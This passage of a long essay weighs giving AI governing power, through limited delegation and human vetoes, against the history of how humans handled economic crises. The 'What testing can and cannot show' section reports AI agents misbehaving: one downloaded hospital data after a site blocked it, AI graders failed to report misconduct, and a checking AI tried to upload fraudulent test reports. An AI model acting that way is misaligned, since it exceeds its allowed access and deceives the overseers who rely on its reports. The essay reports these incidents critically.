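Humans already seize power and rule for their own ends. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Presidents have also cancelled elections, packed courts and enriched their families. An AI that cannot be removed therefore has to be compared with a human who cannot be removed, and who may well be cruel, corrupt or vengeful.

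Even so, a dictator's rule ends eventually. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Franco's death in 1975, and China's leaders reversed much of Mao's economic policy after he died in 1976. An AI does not age, and it may not need the officers and officials who can turn against a human ruler. The long history of coups is also a reason to worry more about AI, because people who would otherwise stage a coup could take power by controlling the AI.

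### What testing can and cannot show

Engineers can test, copy and inspect software in ways that are impossible with a politician. HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト* summarises a study in which Texas A&M University researchers built offline versions of 108 reported accidents with AI agents. They reproduced the original harm in 96, though some cases needed an older or weaker model or changes to the set-up.

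They also recreated each accident with only the suspected cause removed, and compared possible safeguards. Reminding an agent of a rule, such as an instruction not to change anything, did not prevent most of the harm.

Testing also revealed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. Investigators of the July attack could read the reasoning the agents had written down as they worked. Such reasoning can be misleading, but a parliamentary inquiry has no comparable record of a minister's thinking.

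Yet the same events show that testing can miss a lot. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two further incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website after the site blocked its first request. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, the AI marking the agent's answers did not consistently report the misconduct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that OpenAI's training rewarded successful cheating in this way, because a scoring program that doesn't notice cheating rewards it anyway. In another incident, on 6 October, the AI doing the checking tried to upload fraudulent reports about a test's results.

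Outside inspectors have had little time and limited access. The three investigators of the July attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company could remove information from their report, but they stated that, apart from exceptions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and would have to establish whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work.

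Inspectors also depend on what companies tell them. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators details. No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that it had cooperated constructively and that every major laboratory had identified the same problem, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

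Current testing can therefore find serious faults, but it cannot show that none remain. That may be good enough for a system that people can withdraw when they find another fault. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it still controlled the model. A country that found the same faults in an AI whose power it could not take back would have no way to act on them.

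## Limited delegation: advice, triggers and human vetoes

A government could let an AI make certain decisions without giving it power permanently. Citizens would set the goals, and officials could overrule the AI. Supporters of this middle position hope to gain most of the benefits an AI can offer and still be able to correct its mistakes.

### Sætra's shallow defence

The political scientist Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, would hand over more than most of them. His AI would choose policies and carry them out, and citizens would decide what the policies were for. He starts from three premises:

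1. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and the first task of politics is to work out what those values are.
2. Governments should adopt the policies that do best by that standard.
3. In certain areas, including complex social and macroeconomic questions, AI is better than humans at finding and enacting such policies.

Sætra assumes the third premise and tells readers to treat his paper as void until that premise comes true. He imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin to set technical doubts aside. People give it goals and limits, and it returns decisions. Its policies beat those of human experts in rigorous tests, but nobody can discover how it reasons. He then asks whether five objections should stop a society from using it.

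Aristotle thought that people fulfil their nature by taking part in politics, which the box would seem to prevent. Sætra replies that few people take much part now, and that a debate about basic values would be easier to join than one about tax law. He gives a similar answer to those who think a government is legitimate only if people participate in it. Everyone would be in the same position, free to argue about society's direction but excluded from the details. He also cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. Deliveries became more efficient, and people thought the results were fairer.

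Another objection is that machines lack morality and so should not make decisions that affect people's lives. Sætra answers that this objection, taken literally, would rule out fraud detection and even brake assistance in cars. He thinks the real issue is who is accountable for the machine. That could be its maker, or a human council that gives the AI its goals and supervises it.

The remaining objection is that nobody could follow the AI's reasoning. Sætra points out that politicians don't fully understand their economists either, and suggests judging the AI by its results. Danaher had already rejected the comparison, because a fault in present governments does not excuse a more serious one. Sætra answers that he only has to show an improvement on what we have. If policy gets better and nothing else gets worse, he would accept the change. But this only works if people can measure the results,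 and Rost doubts they could do so with a very capable AI.

Sætra calls his defence shallow partly because it leaves out bias, privacy and liberty. It also comes with conditions. People must keep control of society's basic goals, through a reduced form of representative democracy or new kinds of mass participation. They must supervise the AI closely, since the companies that build it want profits. They must also have backup systems and be able to step in, because many programs trained on normal behaviour worked poorly during the 2020 pandemic.

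That last condition is awkward for anyone who wants an AI mainly for crises, because it brings human rulers back when, according to the argument from human weakness, they are at their worst.

Sætra has since become more cautious. In *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, he says that AI should support citizens' deliberation without replacing it. In *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, a Pondering AI interview, he warns against going "all out" on technocracy. He says that every democracy contains some technocracy, but that people discover what they want through slow and messy arguments about policy, and a society that delegates too much loses that process. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier plan, in which citizens would settle their values and leave the policies to a machine.

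### Advice and automatic triggers

In the lightest form of delegation, the AI gives advice with published reasons, and a minister who rejects it has to explain why in public. During a bank run, publication would have to wait, because depositors would withdraw their money within hours of seeing an official estimate that their bank had a 30% chance of being insolvent.

Even private advice from an AI system can shape a decision long before policymakers make it. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, points out that a system influences policymakers by affecting which risks and scenarios they consider. She wants central banks to record what the system produced, who reviewed it, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it.

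An automatic trigger goes further by starting a measure when an indicator crosses a threshold. Unemployment benefits already work a little like this, since spending rises as people lose their jobs, without a vote in parliament. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. On past data, her rule had identified American recessions early and reliably. In the summer of 2024 the rate crossed the threshold, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, and no recession followed. Sahm had warned that this might be a false alarm, but an automatic system would have sent the money.

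Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, want automatic triggers for central bank lending to banks. They expect banks' AI systems to shorten runs from days to minutes or hours, leaving no time for a committee to meet. They also think that waiting for human approval could make a run more likely, because a bank's system would try to predict the central bank's response. If it expected a slow one, its safest move would be to sell before everyone else, whereas knowing that the money was certain to arrive would give it a reason to wait.

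In the simplest version of one proposal, the central bank would lend automatically when market indicators reach a set level. In a more ambitious version, the central bank's AI would query the banks' systems about how they would react to various measures, simulate the results and carry out the best measure, either alone or with a person watching.

Both need safeguards, or banks would gamble knowing that help was coming. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest requiring collateral and applying a *haircut*, which means lending less than the collateral's stated value. The bank in the first section has loans and bonds worth 100 billion on its books and 90 billion in deposits. With a 20% haircut, it can borrow 80 billion to pay the depositors who leave. If its assets are really worth 95 billion, the central bank and the remaining depositors can all be repaid. If they are worth only 80 billion, the central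 bank is repaid in full and the depositors who stayed lose their entire 10 billion. With a 10% haircut, the bank could borrow 90 billion and pay every depositor, but if its assets were worth only 80 billion, the central bank would lose 10 billion.

The computer scientist Bryan Ford argued in *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020) that AI may run the low-level machinery of government but has no legitimate role in defining policy. The haircut in this example is a policy choice, although it looks technical, because it determines whether the public or the slowest depositors pay. Someone accountable should therefore choose the percentage, even if software does the lending.

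A badly designed trigger can also start the panic it is meant to stop. A 2014 American rule let certain money market funds, which many companies use like bank accounts, restrict withdrawals once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020 investors withdrew fastest from the funds approaching 30%, because they wanted their money out before any restrictions began. The regulator removed the link between the 30% threshold and withdrawal restrictions in 2023. Automatic lending avoids this problem only while the money lasts. With the 20% haircut, the loans would not cover the last 10 billion of withdrawals, so people would still have a reason to withdraw early.

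### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do but may drift from the purpose they were given. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) applies American administrative law only to the question of when AI should help govern AI, but the same rules suit an AI with powers over banks.

Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court established this test in 1928, when it ruled that Congress had met it by letting the president adjust tariffs to equalise production costs at home and abroad. Congress must also be very explicit when it delegates "major questions". An AI might therefore lend up to 20 billion under a general mandate, but it would need express permission to take depositors' money. In 2024 the Court also stopped judges from deferring to agencies' own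 readings of unclear laws, and by the same logic an AI should not decide how far its own mandate extends.

Judges don't need to be experts to check how an agency reached a decision. In the early 1980s the American car safety agency dropped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts because it had concluded that many drivers would detach the belts. In 1983 the Supreme Court sent the decision back because the agency had not explained why it didn't require airbags alone. A court could likewise ask whether an AI had considered lending to a bank before closing it.

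Agencies must also defend their decisions with the reasons they had at the time, not better ones they thought of later. This is harder to enforce against a language model, whose explanations can leave out what influenced it. Caputo is hopeful that tools for examining a model's internal workings and its written reasoning could eventually give a better guarantee than courts have with human officials. For now, a court would learn more from rerunning the system than from reading its explanations.

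American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it. A government couldn't do this over a weekend, but it could consult people beforehand about the size of a haircut or the order in which creditors lose money. Any review of a particular decision would then have to be very quick or happen afterwards.

When the European Union's bank resolution board decides how to wind up a failing bank, its plan takes effect only if neither the European Commission nor the member states' ministers object within 24 hours. In June 2017 the board wiped out the shareholders of Banco Popular and sold the bank to Santander for one euro. The Commission had only part of a night to consider the plan before approving it. The EU's highest court held in 2024 that this approval gave the plan its legal force, so responsibility lay with the Commission.

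### The conflict between override and commitment

An AI ordered to impose a failed bank's losses on large depositors will make them careful about where they keep their money only if they believe its decision will stand. They won't believe this if a minister can easily overrule the AI. Making overrides harder would strengthen the commitment, but it would also make the minister less accountable and less able to correct the AI when it closes a sound bank.

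Suppose, to use invented figures, that each failed bank has a shortfall of 10 billion that somebody must cover, and that making depositors cover it spreads panic and costs the economy another 15 billion. With an easy override, the minister always prevents the panic, but depositors stop being careful and ten banks fail in a century. With a hard override, only three fail, but each costs 25 billion. Suppose also that wrongly closing a sound bank costs 20 billion, and that a minister with an easy override would always notice the mistake and reverse it in time.

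| Mistaken closures in a century | Cost with an easy override | Cost with a hard override |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 billion | 75 billion |
| One | 100 billion | 95 billion |
| Two | 100 billion | 115 billion |

The hard override is better if the AI makes no more than one mistake. So the choice depends on how much more careful banks would become and how often the AI would be wrong, and nobody knows either figure.

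A delay is one way to make an override harder. If a minister's rescue of a bank takes effect only after a month, depositors can't count on getting their money right away. But a sound bank that the AI closed by mistake would lose its customers and staff during that month. Parliament could repay depositors later, but if they expected that, the delay would no longer make them careful.

The United States has tried requiring a supermajority to override a banking rule. Since 1991, its deposit insurer has had to deal with failed banks in the cheapest way, which often means losses for large depositors. An exception needs the approval of two-thirds of the insurer's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary, who must consult the president. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, 10 March 2023. By Sunday evening, both boards had voted unanimously for an exception that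 protected all of the bank's depositors.

They may have been right, but the two-thirds rule did little to restrain them because they all feared a wider panic. A supermajority requirement is an obstacle only when people disagree, and they are more likely to disagree about whether an AI has misjudged a bank's loans than about a rescue during a panic. The rule could therefore allow rescues while making it harder to correct the AI's errors.

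Congress found a better design for closing military bases, which nearly every member supports in principle but resists when the base is in their own area. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission listed the bases to close, and once the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days. Congress never did so in four rounds, because no member could save a local base without saving all the others. A minister might similarly have to accept or reject an AI's whole crisis plan, with no power to exempt a favoured bank. However, Congress has not authorised another round since 2005, so the commitment lasted only as long as legislators kept renewing it.

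Another option is an override that is legally easy but embarrassing to use. Since 1967, Canada's finance minister has been able to give the central bank a written order on monetary policy, which must be specific, limited in time and public. No minister has ever issued one. Part of the deterrent is that the governor would probably resign in protest, which an AI can't do. Publicity should still discourage quiet favours, such as an interest rate cut before an election. It would do much less to discourage a bank rescue, because ministers are glad to be seen saving people's deposits.

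### Whether human vetoes work

An override is useful only if officials can tell when to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, software in Poland sorted unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks were supposed to review its recommendations, but they questioned fewer than 1% of them, according to *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*. That looks like rubber-stamping, although the figure alone doesn't establish how many recommendations deserved a challenge.

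*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence. Experiments can measure it because the researchers know the right answer. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the important events, while those with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it missed. Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong.

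People also reject good advice. Caputo notes that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions. In 2023 Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When overruling it, 90% of the judges made worse decisions than the algorithm. The other 10% made better ones, so removing the override would also have prevented some good decisions.

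Evidence from Allegheny County is more encouraging. A fault caused the child-welfare tool there to display some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. Staff could also draw on their conversations with callers and on other records.

This suggests that vetoes work best when the reviewer knows something the machine does not. A bank supervisor who has dealt with a bank's managers for years may notice that a valuation looks wrong, but a minister who sees only the AI's summary has little to compare it with. A 2024 review of 106 experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, is consistent with this. People working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to outperform both on tasks where people alone did better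 than the AI. So if an AI became better than officials at managing crises, as Sætra assumes, a human veto might make its decisions worse on average. The veto could still be worth having as protection against rare disasters.

### What governments let AI do now

Central banks use AI mainly to prepare decisions. Since the end of 2022, a machine-learning model with about 60 indicators has helped the European Central Bank's staff prepare interest rate decisions, according to Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026). The bank has also developed an indicator that uses language models and news reports to estimate how likely and how severe threats to the financial system are, according to Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks*. The president of Germany's central bank uses AI to check whether his speeches favour high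 or low interest rates too strongly, according to Reuters' *Bundesbank chief uses AI to check dovish-hawkish balance in speeches* (2025).

Many other central banks were still beginning to adopt AI in 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The BIS's *Data science in central banking* (2026) lists economic analysis, statistics, bank supervision and payments oversight among the uses they are exploring. But use is growing quickly. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments rated AI's effect on their work at three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in earlier surveys.

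AI does not make the final decision in any of these cases. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), from a think tank that works with central banks, found that the banks kept AI away from decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences. The most advanced users were also the most worried, partly because AI tools often misread unusual situations. The group behind the research was made up of ten central banks with about $6.5 trillion in assets, and its main concern was that AI-driven behaviour could "accelerate future crises" (NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* (2025)).

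Elsewhere in government, some software has more power, though Albania's Diella has none of its own despite the title of minister. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* describes public authorities that use automated systems to handle applications, predict risks and specify possible penalties. The European Central Bank's economists and Governing Council can catch an error in its model before it affects an interest rate, but assessors can't correct Australia's home care tool.

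## How human governments have handled economic crises

Fear of voters is only one reason human governments make bad decisions in economic crises. The economics of the day may be wrong, leaders may lack vital figures or protect somebody's interests, and the law may forbid the measure that would work. Supporters of giving AI more power often assume that human governments fail in crises and would do better without the fear of voters. A ruler without that fear might also show less favouritism, but would still follow a wrong economic theory as closely as any other ruler.

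### The United States, 1929 to 1933

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 1928 and 1929 to curb stock speculation, which slowed the economy. From the autumn of 1930, depositors ran on one group of banks after another. Congress had created the Fed partly to lend to banks in a panic, but the Fed did little to help them. According to Richardson's *The Great Depression*, the money supply fell by nearly 30%. Wheelock's *Monetary Policy in the Great Depression* (1992) records that about 9,000 banks failed, output fell by a third and unemployment rose from under 4% to 25%.

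Fed officials disagreed about what a central bank should do. Some believed it should lend to sound banks in a panic. Others followed the *real bills doctrine*, under which a central bank lends more when business expands and less when it shrinks. A few, including the Treasury secretary, Andrew Mellon, were "liquidationists", who wanted weak banks to fail so that a healthier economy could emerge.

Officials also misread the figures they had. Interest rates on safe short-term loans were very low, so many concluded that money was plentiful. But prices were falling, which raised the real cost of borrowing. A borrower who pays 2% interest while prices fall by 8% repays about 11% more in purchasing power than she borrowed. Measured this way, short-term rates were above 10% in 1930 and 1931. The shrinking money supply would have been a warning, but the Fed did not measure it at the time, as Wheelock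 notes in *The Great Depression: Where Was the Fed?* Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, though Dominguez, Fair and Shapiro (1988), in *Forecasting the Depression*, found nothing in the data of the time to show that the forecasters should have known better.

Mississippi provides a rare test of how much the real bills doctrine mattered. The state was split between two of the Fed's twelve districts, but both halves had the same state laws and went through the same panic. The Atlanta Reserve Bank, which covered the south, lent freely to banks in trouble, while the St. Louis Reserve Bank, which covered the north, followed the doctrine. In a 2009 study, Gary Richardson and William Troost found that between July 1930 and July 1931 the number of banks fell by 10% in the south, from 135 to 121, and by 20% in the north, from 165 to 132.

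Friedman and the economic historian Anna Schwartz believed that one able leader, Benjamin Strong, could have prevented the disaster. Strong dominated the Fed from New York until he died in 1928. Wheelock shows that it is hard to be sure what he would have done. In 1922 Strong said that the Fed should supply enough money to avoid depressing prices, but four years later he told Congress that resisting a fall in prices might do more harm than good. He also saw advantages in the severe deflation of 1920–21. He might have acted sooner than his successors, or he might have let the banks fail as they did.

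The law was a smaller obstacle than officials claimed. The United States had promised to exchange dollars for gold, and after Britain abandoned a similar promise in September 1931, foreigners withdrew so much that the American gold stock fell by 15% in six weeks. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates to stop the withdrawals, although American banks were collapsing. It also said it lacked the gold that the law required to back large purchases of government bonds, which would have put money into the banks. But simulations in *Was Expansionary Monetary Policy Feasible During the Great Contraction?* (Bordo, Choudhri and Schwartz, 2002) suggest that such purchases in late 1930 or late 1931 would have averted the panics without endangering the dollar's link to gold.

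Congress relaxed the rule in 1932 and pressed the Fed to act. The Fed bought $1.1 billion of bonds between February and July, but largely stopped once Congress adjourned for the summer. Hsieh and Romer (2001), in *Was the Federal Reserve Fettered?*, blame the halt on a flawed theory and quarrels among the Reserve Banks, and find little evidence that anyone feared for the dollar. *Monetary Policy, Loan Liquidation, and Industrial Conflict* (Epstein and Ferguson, 1984) argues instead that the Fed was protecting the profits of private banks, which earned less when interest rates fell.

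On either account, loss of nerve played a minor part. A single ruler could at least have ended the quarrels, but one who held firmly to the view that failing banks and businesses should be left to fail would have made the Depression worse. The elected politicians, who faced voters that November, wanted a policy closer to the right one than the unelected officials did.

### The crisis of 2008

In *Back from the Brink*, a 2009 speech, Christina Romer, then a senior economic adviser to President Obama, argued that the shocks of 2008 were at least as large as those of 1929. Yet output fell only about 5% and unemployment peaked near 10%, according to the St. Louis Fed. This time the Fed cut interest rates almost to zero and lent enormous sums, and Congress provided money to rebuild the banks' capital. *Lessons learned?* (Wheelock, 2010) notes that economists widely credit such measures with limiting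 the damage.

The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, had spent much of his career studying the Depression. In 2002 he told Friedman, on the Fed's behalf, that "we won't do it again". He was presumably as prone to fear or fatigue as the officials of 1931, but he had a better theory and much more authority over the Reserve Banks.

Officials had still failed to see the crisis coming. In May 2007 Bernanke said he did not expect trouble with risky mortgages to spread far. Losses on those mortgages were scattered through the private accounts of banks and funds around the world, so nobody could add them up. The day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, in September 2008, the Fed left interest rates unchanged, partly because officials worried about inflation. Bernanke later called this a mistake.

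The officials who let Lehman fail said they could not legally rescue it, because the Fed could lend only against adequate collateral. The economist Laurence Ball examined the records and concluded in 2018 that Lehman probably had enough collateral. He thought officials had not seriously checked, and that the Treasury secretary opposed another unpopular rescue. If Ball is right, political fear contributed to one of the worst decisions of the crisis.

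Fear of voters is easier to see in Congress. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue fund by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell by almost 9% that day. The election was five weeks away, and 30 of the 38 members in close races voted no, by the statistician Nate Silver's count. A ruler who never faced an election might have approved the fund at once, but the delay lasted only four days, and the version that passed also raised the limit on deposit insurance.

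Better monetary policy could not have prevented all the damage. *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026) simulates the crisis in a model where central banks lose influence when investors can no longer bear much risk. If the central bank follows the Taylor rule, the economy loses a total of 18.5% of one quarter's output between 2008 and 2013. The loss falls to 14.1% under a simple rule designed for the model and to 12.2% under the best possible policy, so about two-thirds of the damage would have happened anyway. These figures depend on the model and leave out whatever earlier regulation might have prevented.

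### The euro area, 2010 to 2012

In late 2009, Greece revealed that its government deficit was far larger than it had reported. Investors began to doubt that Greece could repay its debts, and later had the same doubts about Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy. None of these countries could print euros, so each faced something like a bank run on its government. Investors who feared that others would stop lending demanded higher interest, which made the debts harder to repay.

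In May 2010 other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund promised Greece €110 billion in loans, in return for deep spending cuts and tax rises. Many economists already thought Greece could not repay all it owed. Yet private lenders, including French and German banks, did not have to accept losses until March 2012, when they gave up more than half the face value of their remaining bonds. By then Greece had repaid many other bonds in full.

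This was mainly a conflict of interests. Cutting Greece's debt earlier would have hurt the banks that had lent to it, and perhaps the governments that would have had to rescue those banks. The rescue loans moved much of the risk to taxpayers in other countries and left Greeks with years of austerity. As in the bank run in the first section, somebody had to bear a loss, and staying calm could not settle who. European treaties also barred countries from taking on each other's debts and the European Central Bank (ECB) from lending directly to governments.

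Mistaken economic theory made Europe's crisis worse. In 2013 Olivier Blanchard, the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh found that forecasters had substantially underestimated how much spending cuts would shrink European economies. Forecasters typically assumed that a euro of cuts would reduce output by about half a euro, but the true figure early in the crisis was probably a euro or more. The European Central Bank, one of the world's most independent central banks, raised interest rates twice in 2011 in response to higher oil prices and reversed both increases by the end of the year.

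The turning point also came from the ECB, in July 2012, when its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bank then offered to buy the bonds of troubled countries that accepted certain conditions. It never bought any under this programme, because the promise alone brought interest rates down. The Belgian economist Paul De Grauwe had explained in 2011 why such a promise could work, so a bolder central bank might have made it a year earlier. But the German central bank opposed the plan, and the EU's highest court did not confirm that it was legal until 2015.

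Greek output fell by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013, and unemployment in Greece and Spain passed 26%. A single ruler of the euro area could have acted faster, but only with the power to make Germans pay for Greeks or Greeks pay for Germans. Voters in neither country had given anyone that power.

### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

Prices began to rise quickly in 2021, as the pandemic disrupted supplies and governments spent heavily to support their citizens. In June 2021, policymakers at the US Federal Reserve expected inflation of about 2% in 2022, but it was nearly 6% on the measure they use. They kept interest rates near zero until March 2022, when inflation was already at its highest in forty years.

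In *Future of the Fed* (Orphanides, 2026), the economist Athanasios Orphanides calls this "a policy error". He compares the Fed's decisions with a simple rule that raises the interest rate whenever forecasts put inflation above its target or growth above its normal pace. But a rule that relies on forecasts can fail when the forecasts are wrong. Bordo points out that every measure of the money supply had surged in 2020 and 2021, and argues that central banks ignored a clear warning. He belongs to a committee of outside economists who watch for such warnings, and he admits that it wrongly predicted high inflation in the 1980s.

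The most likely causes of the delay are wrong forecasts and a theory that had worked well for thirty years. Elections don't explain it, because the policymakers were experts whom voters could not dismiss, and they made similar mistakes in several countries at once. Insulating policymakers from voters therefore doesn't protect against either problem. Nakamura and colleagues would blame the policymakers less, since inflation fell again without a recession.

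### 150 years of American monetary policy

Four episodes cannot show whether governments usually handle crises badly. Barnichon and Mesters (2024), in *Evaluating Policy Institutions*, tried to measure how well American monetary policy responded to shocks between 1879 and 2019. They asked how much of each era's inflation and unemployment a better response could have avoided, rather than simply comparing the levels across eras, because even a good central banker may have bad luck.

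Barnichon and Mesters estimate what usually happened after a particular kind of shock, such as a bank panic, given how policymakers normally reacted. They also estimate what a change in the interest rate did on its own. Suppose panics usually lowered inflation by 2 percentage points, and each further one-point cut in the interest rate would have raised it by half a point. A further cut of four points would then have kept inflation steady. One interest rate usually cannot fix both inflation and unemployment, so they look for the response that minimizes the total loss, squaring the deviations as in the inflation model above and giving both goals equal weight.

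They did this for bank panics, military spending, energy prices, inflation expectations and productivity. These shocks and erratic changes in policy explain about 60% of the total loss. The low estimate of avoidable loss includes only this part. The high estimate adds all of the unexplained loss, on the assumption that policymakers could have avoided it too.

| Period | Total loss | Avoidable loss | Average error in the interest rate after a typical shock |
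|---|---|---|---|
| 1879–1912, gold standard, no central bank | 30 | 3 to 17 | 0.6 points |
| 1913–1941, early Fed | 164 | 66 to 101 | 0.5 points |
| 1951–1984, after the war | 18 | 3 to 11 | 0.7 points |
| 1990–2019 | 6.5 | 0.5 to 2.6 | 0.2 points |

Policy responses barely improved for a hundred years, then improved a lot. After a typical bank panic, the early Fed's interest rate was 1.2 percentage points too high. In the last period the error was 0.3 points, small enough to be due to chance. The postwar Fed reacted almost as badly as the early Fed but did much less damage, because either the shocks were smaller or the economy was sturdier.

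The first row is relevant to the case for a ruler that feels no fear. Under the gold standard, the amount of money depended largely on flows of gold, and no official decided how to respond to a panic. This nearly automatic system reacted about as badly as the Federal Reserve did later.

In *Discussion of "Evaluating Policy Institutions"*, the economist David Romer (2024) admires the method more than the conclusions. He objects that some of the "shocks" were partly the Fed's fault. The panics of the 1930s became so severe because the economy was collapsing and the Fed would not lend, so the method understates the damage that bad policy did. It also leaves out the effect of policy on average inflation, which accounted for about a quarter of the postwar loss. The data end in 2019, so they exclude the error of 2021.

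Even so, a decline in human frailty is unlikely to explain the improvement, since people did not become much braver or less tired between 1931 and 2008. Barnichon and Mesters suggest better economic theory, data, forecasting and statistical methods as possible causes, but do not try to separate their effects. Better institutions, perhaps including independent central banks, may also have kept the same frailties in check.

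### Central banks that politicians cannot command

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries over the years 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and around 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Independence made no visible difference to growth or unemployment. This fits the theory that a government gains from binding itself to low inflation.

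But central bank independence may not be the cause of low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have voted out any government that let prices soar, whoever set interest rates. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that where banks and other financial firms strongly oppose inflation, they secure both an independent central bank and low inflation. Legal independence can also fail to protect a central bank from political pressure. President Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 because he wanted lower interest rates, and official inflation passed 80% in 2022.

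Newer studies come closer to showing whether central bank independence itself lowers inflation. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez found in 2020 that greater legal independence went with lower inflation in 118 developing countries, where earlier research had often found no link. When the British government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates in May 1997, the inflation rate that bond prices implied for later years fell by about half a percentage point within weeks. Britain's history and banks had not changed in that time, so they don't explain the fall. Thomas Drechsel counted meetings and calls between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, and used Nixon's campaign against Arthur Burns to identify political pressure. He estimates that such pressure raises prices for years without increasing output.

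Insulating central banks from political pressure probably does help with one problem, the temptation to accept higher inflation in exchange for short-lived growth. But in 1931 and 2011, largely insulated central banks raised interest rates in the middle of a crisis.

### Autocrats

An independent central bank has only one task, and a parliament can change the bank's mandate. So the closest human parallel to a ruling AI is an autocrat, who does not have to fear an election and can follow one plan for decades. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew is the success story people usually cite.

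Autocracy does not seem to help economies on average. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010 and found that democracy raised income per person by about 20% after 25 years, or roughly 0.7% a year. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, which makes simple comparisons misleading, so they compared countries with similar recent growth. Democratic reforms may still coincide with other changes that help an economy, so the figure is uncertain.

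Averages also hide large differences between autocrats. In a 2005 study, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed noticeably after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but not after a democratic leader died. A ruler without checks therefore has more effect on growth, which benefits countries only if they can find good rulers.

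Stephanie Rizio and Ahmed Skali searched data from 1858 to 2010 for autocrats who improved their countries' economies. Some autocrats will preside over high growth by luck. Rizio and Skali found that autocrats with good results were no more common than luck would predict, while autocrats with bad results were more common than that. Even the good results may be exaggerated. In 2022, Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of countries' lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%. A true rate of 3% would be reported as about 4%.

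These studies measure growth over years rather than decisions in a crisis, so the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 is more direct evidence. Local officials reported huge harvests because they feared punishment for admitting failure, and the state kept taking grain from starving villages. Tens of millions of people died. The economist Amartya Sen argued that democracies with a free press avoid famines because newspapers report hunger and governments act on the reports for fear of being voted out.

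Defenders of AI rule can fairly argue that autocrats are a poor guide to how an AI would govern. Autocrats rise by defeating rivals, they enrich their families, and many fear a coup, so they are often less steady than elected leaders. An AI might have none of these traits. But like them, it would face no free opposition, and it would depend on reports from people who had reasons to please it.

### Governments of experts

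Democracies sometimes give power to experts temporarily. In November 2011, when Italy was paying more than 7% interest for ten-year borrowing, Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi resigned. The economist Mario Monti replaced him and formed a cabinet with no party politicians. Within weeks, his government passed a pension reform that earlier governments had avoided, and by March the interest rate had fallen below 5%.

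It is hard to say how much of this was Monti's doing. The ECB began offering banks cheap three-year loans in December, and many used the money to buy government bonds. Italy's borrowing costs passed 6% again in July, while Monti was still in office, and fell only after Draghi's promise. The economy shrank by about 3% in 2012. Because of the pension reform, many people who had already agreed to stop working were left without a wage or a pension, and later governments had to rescue them.

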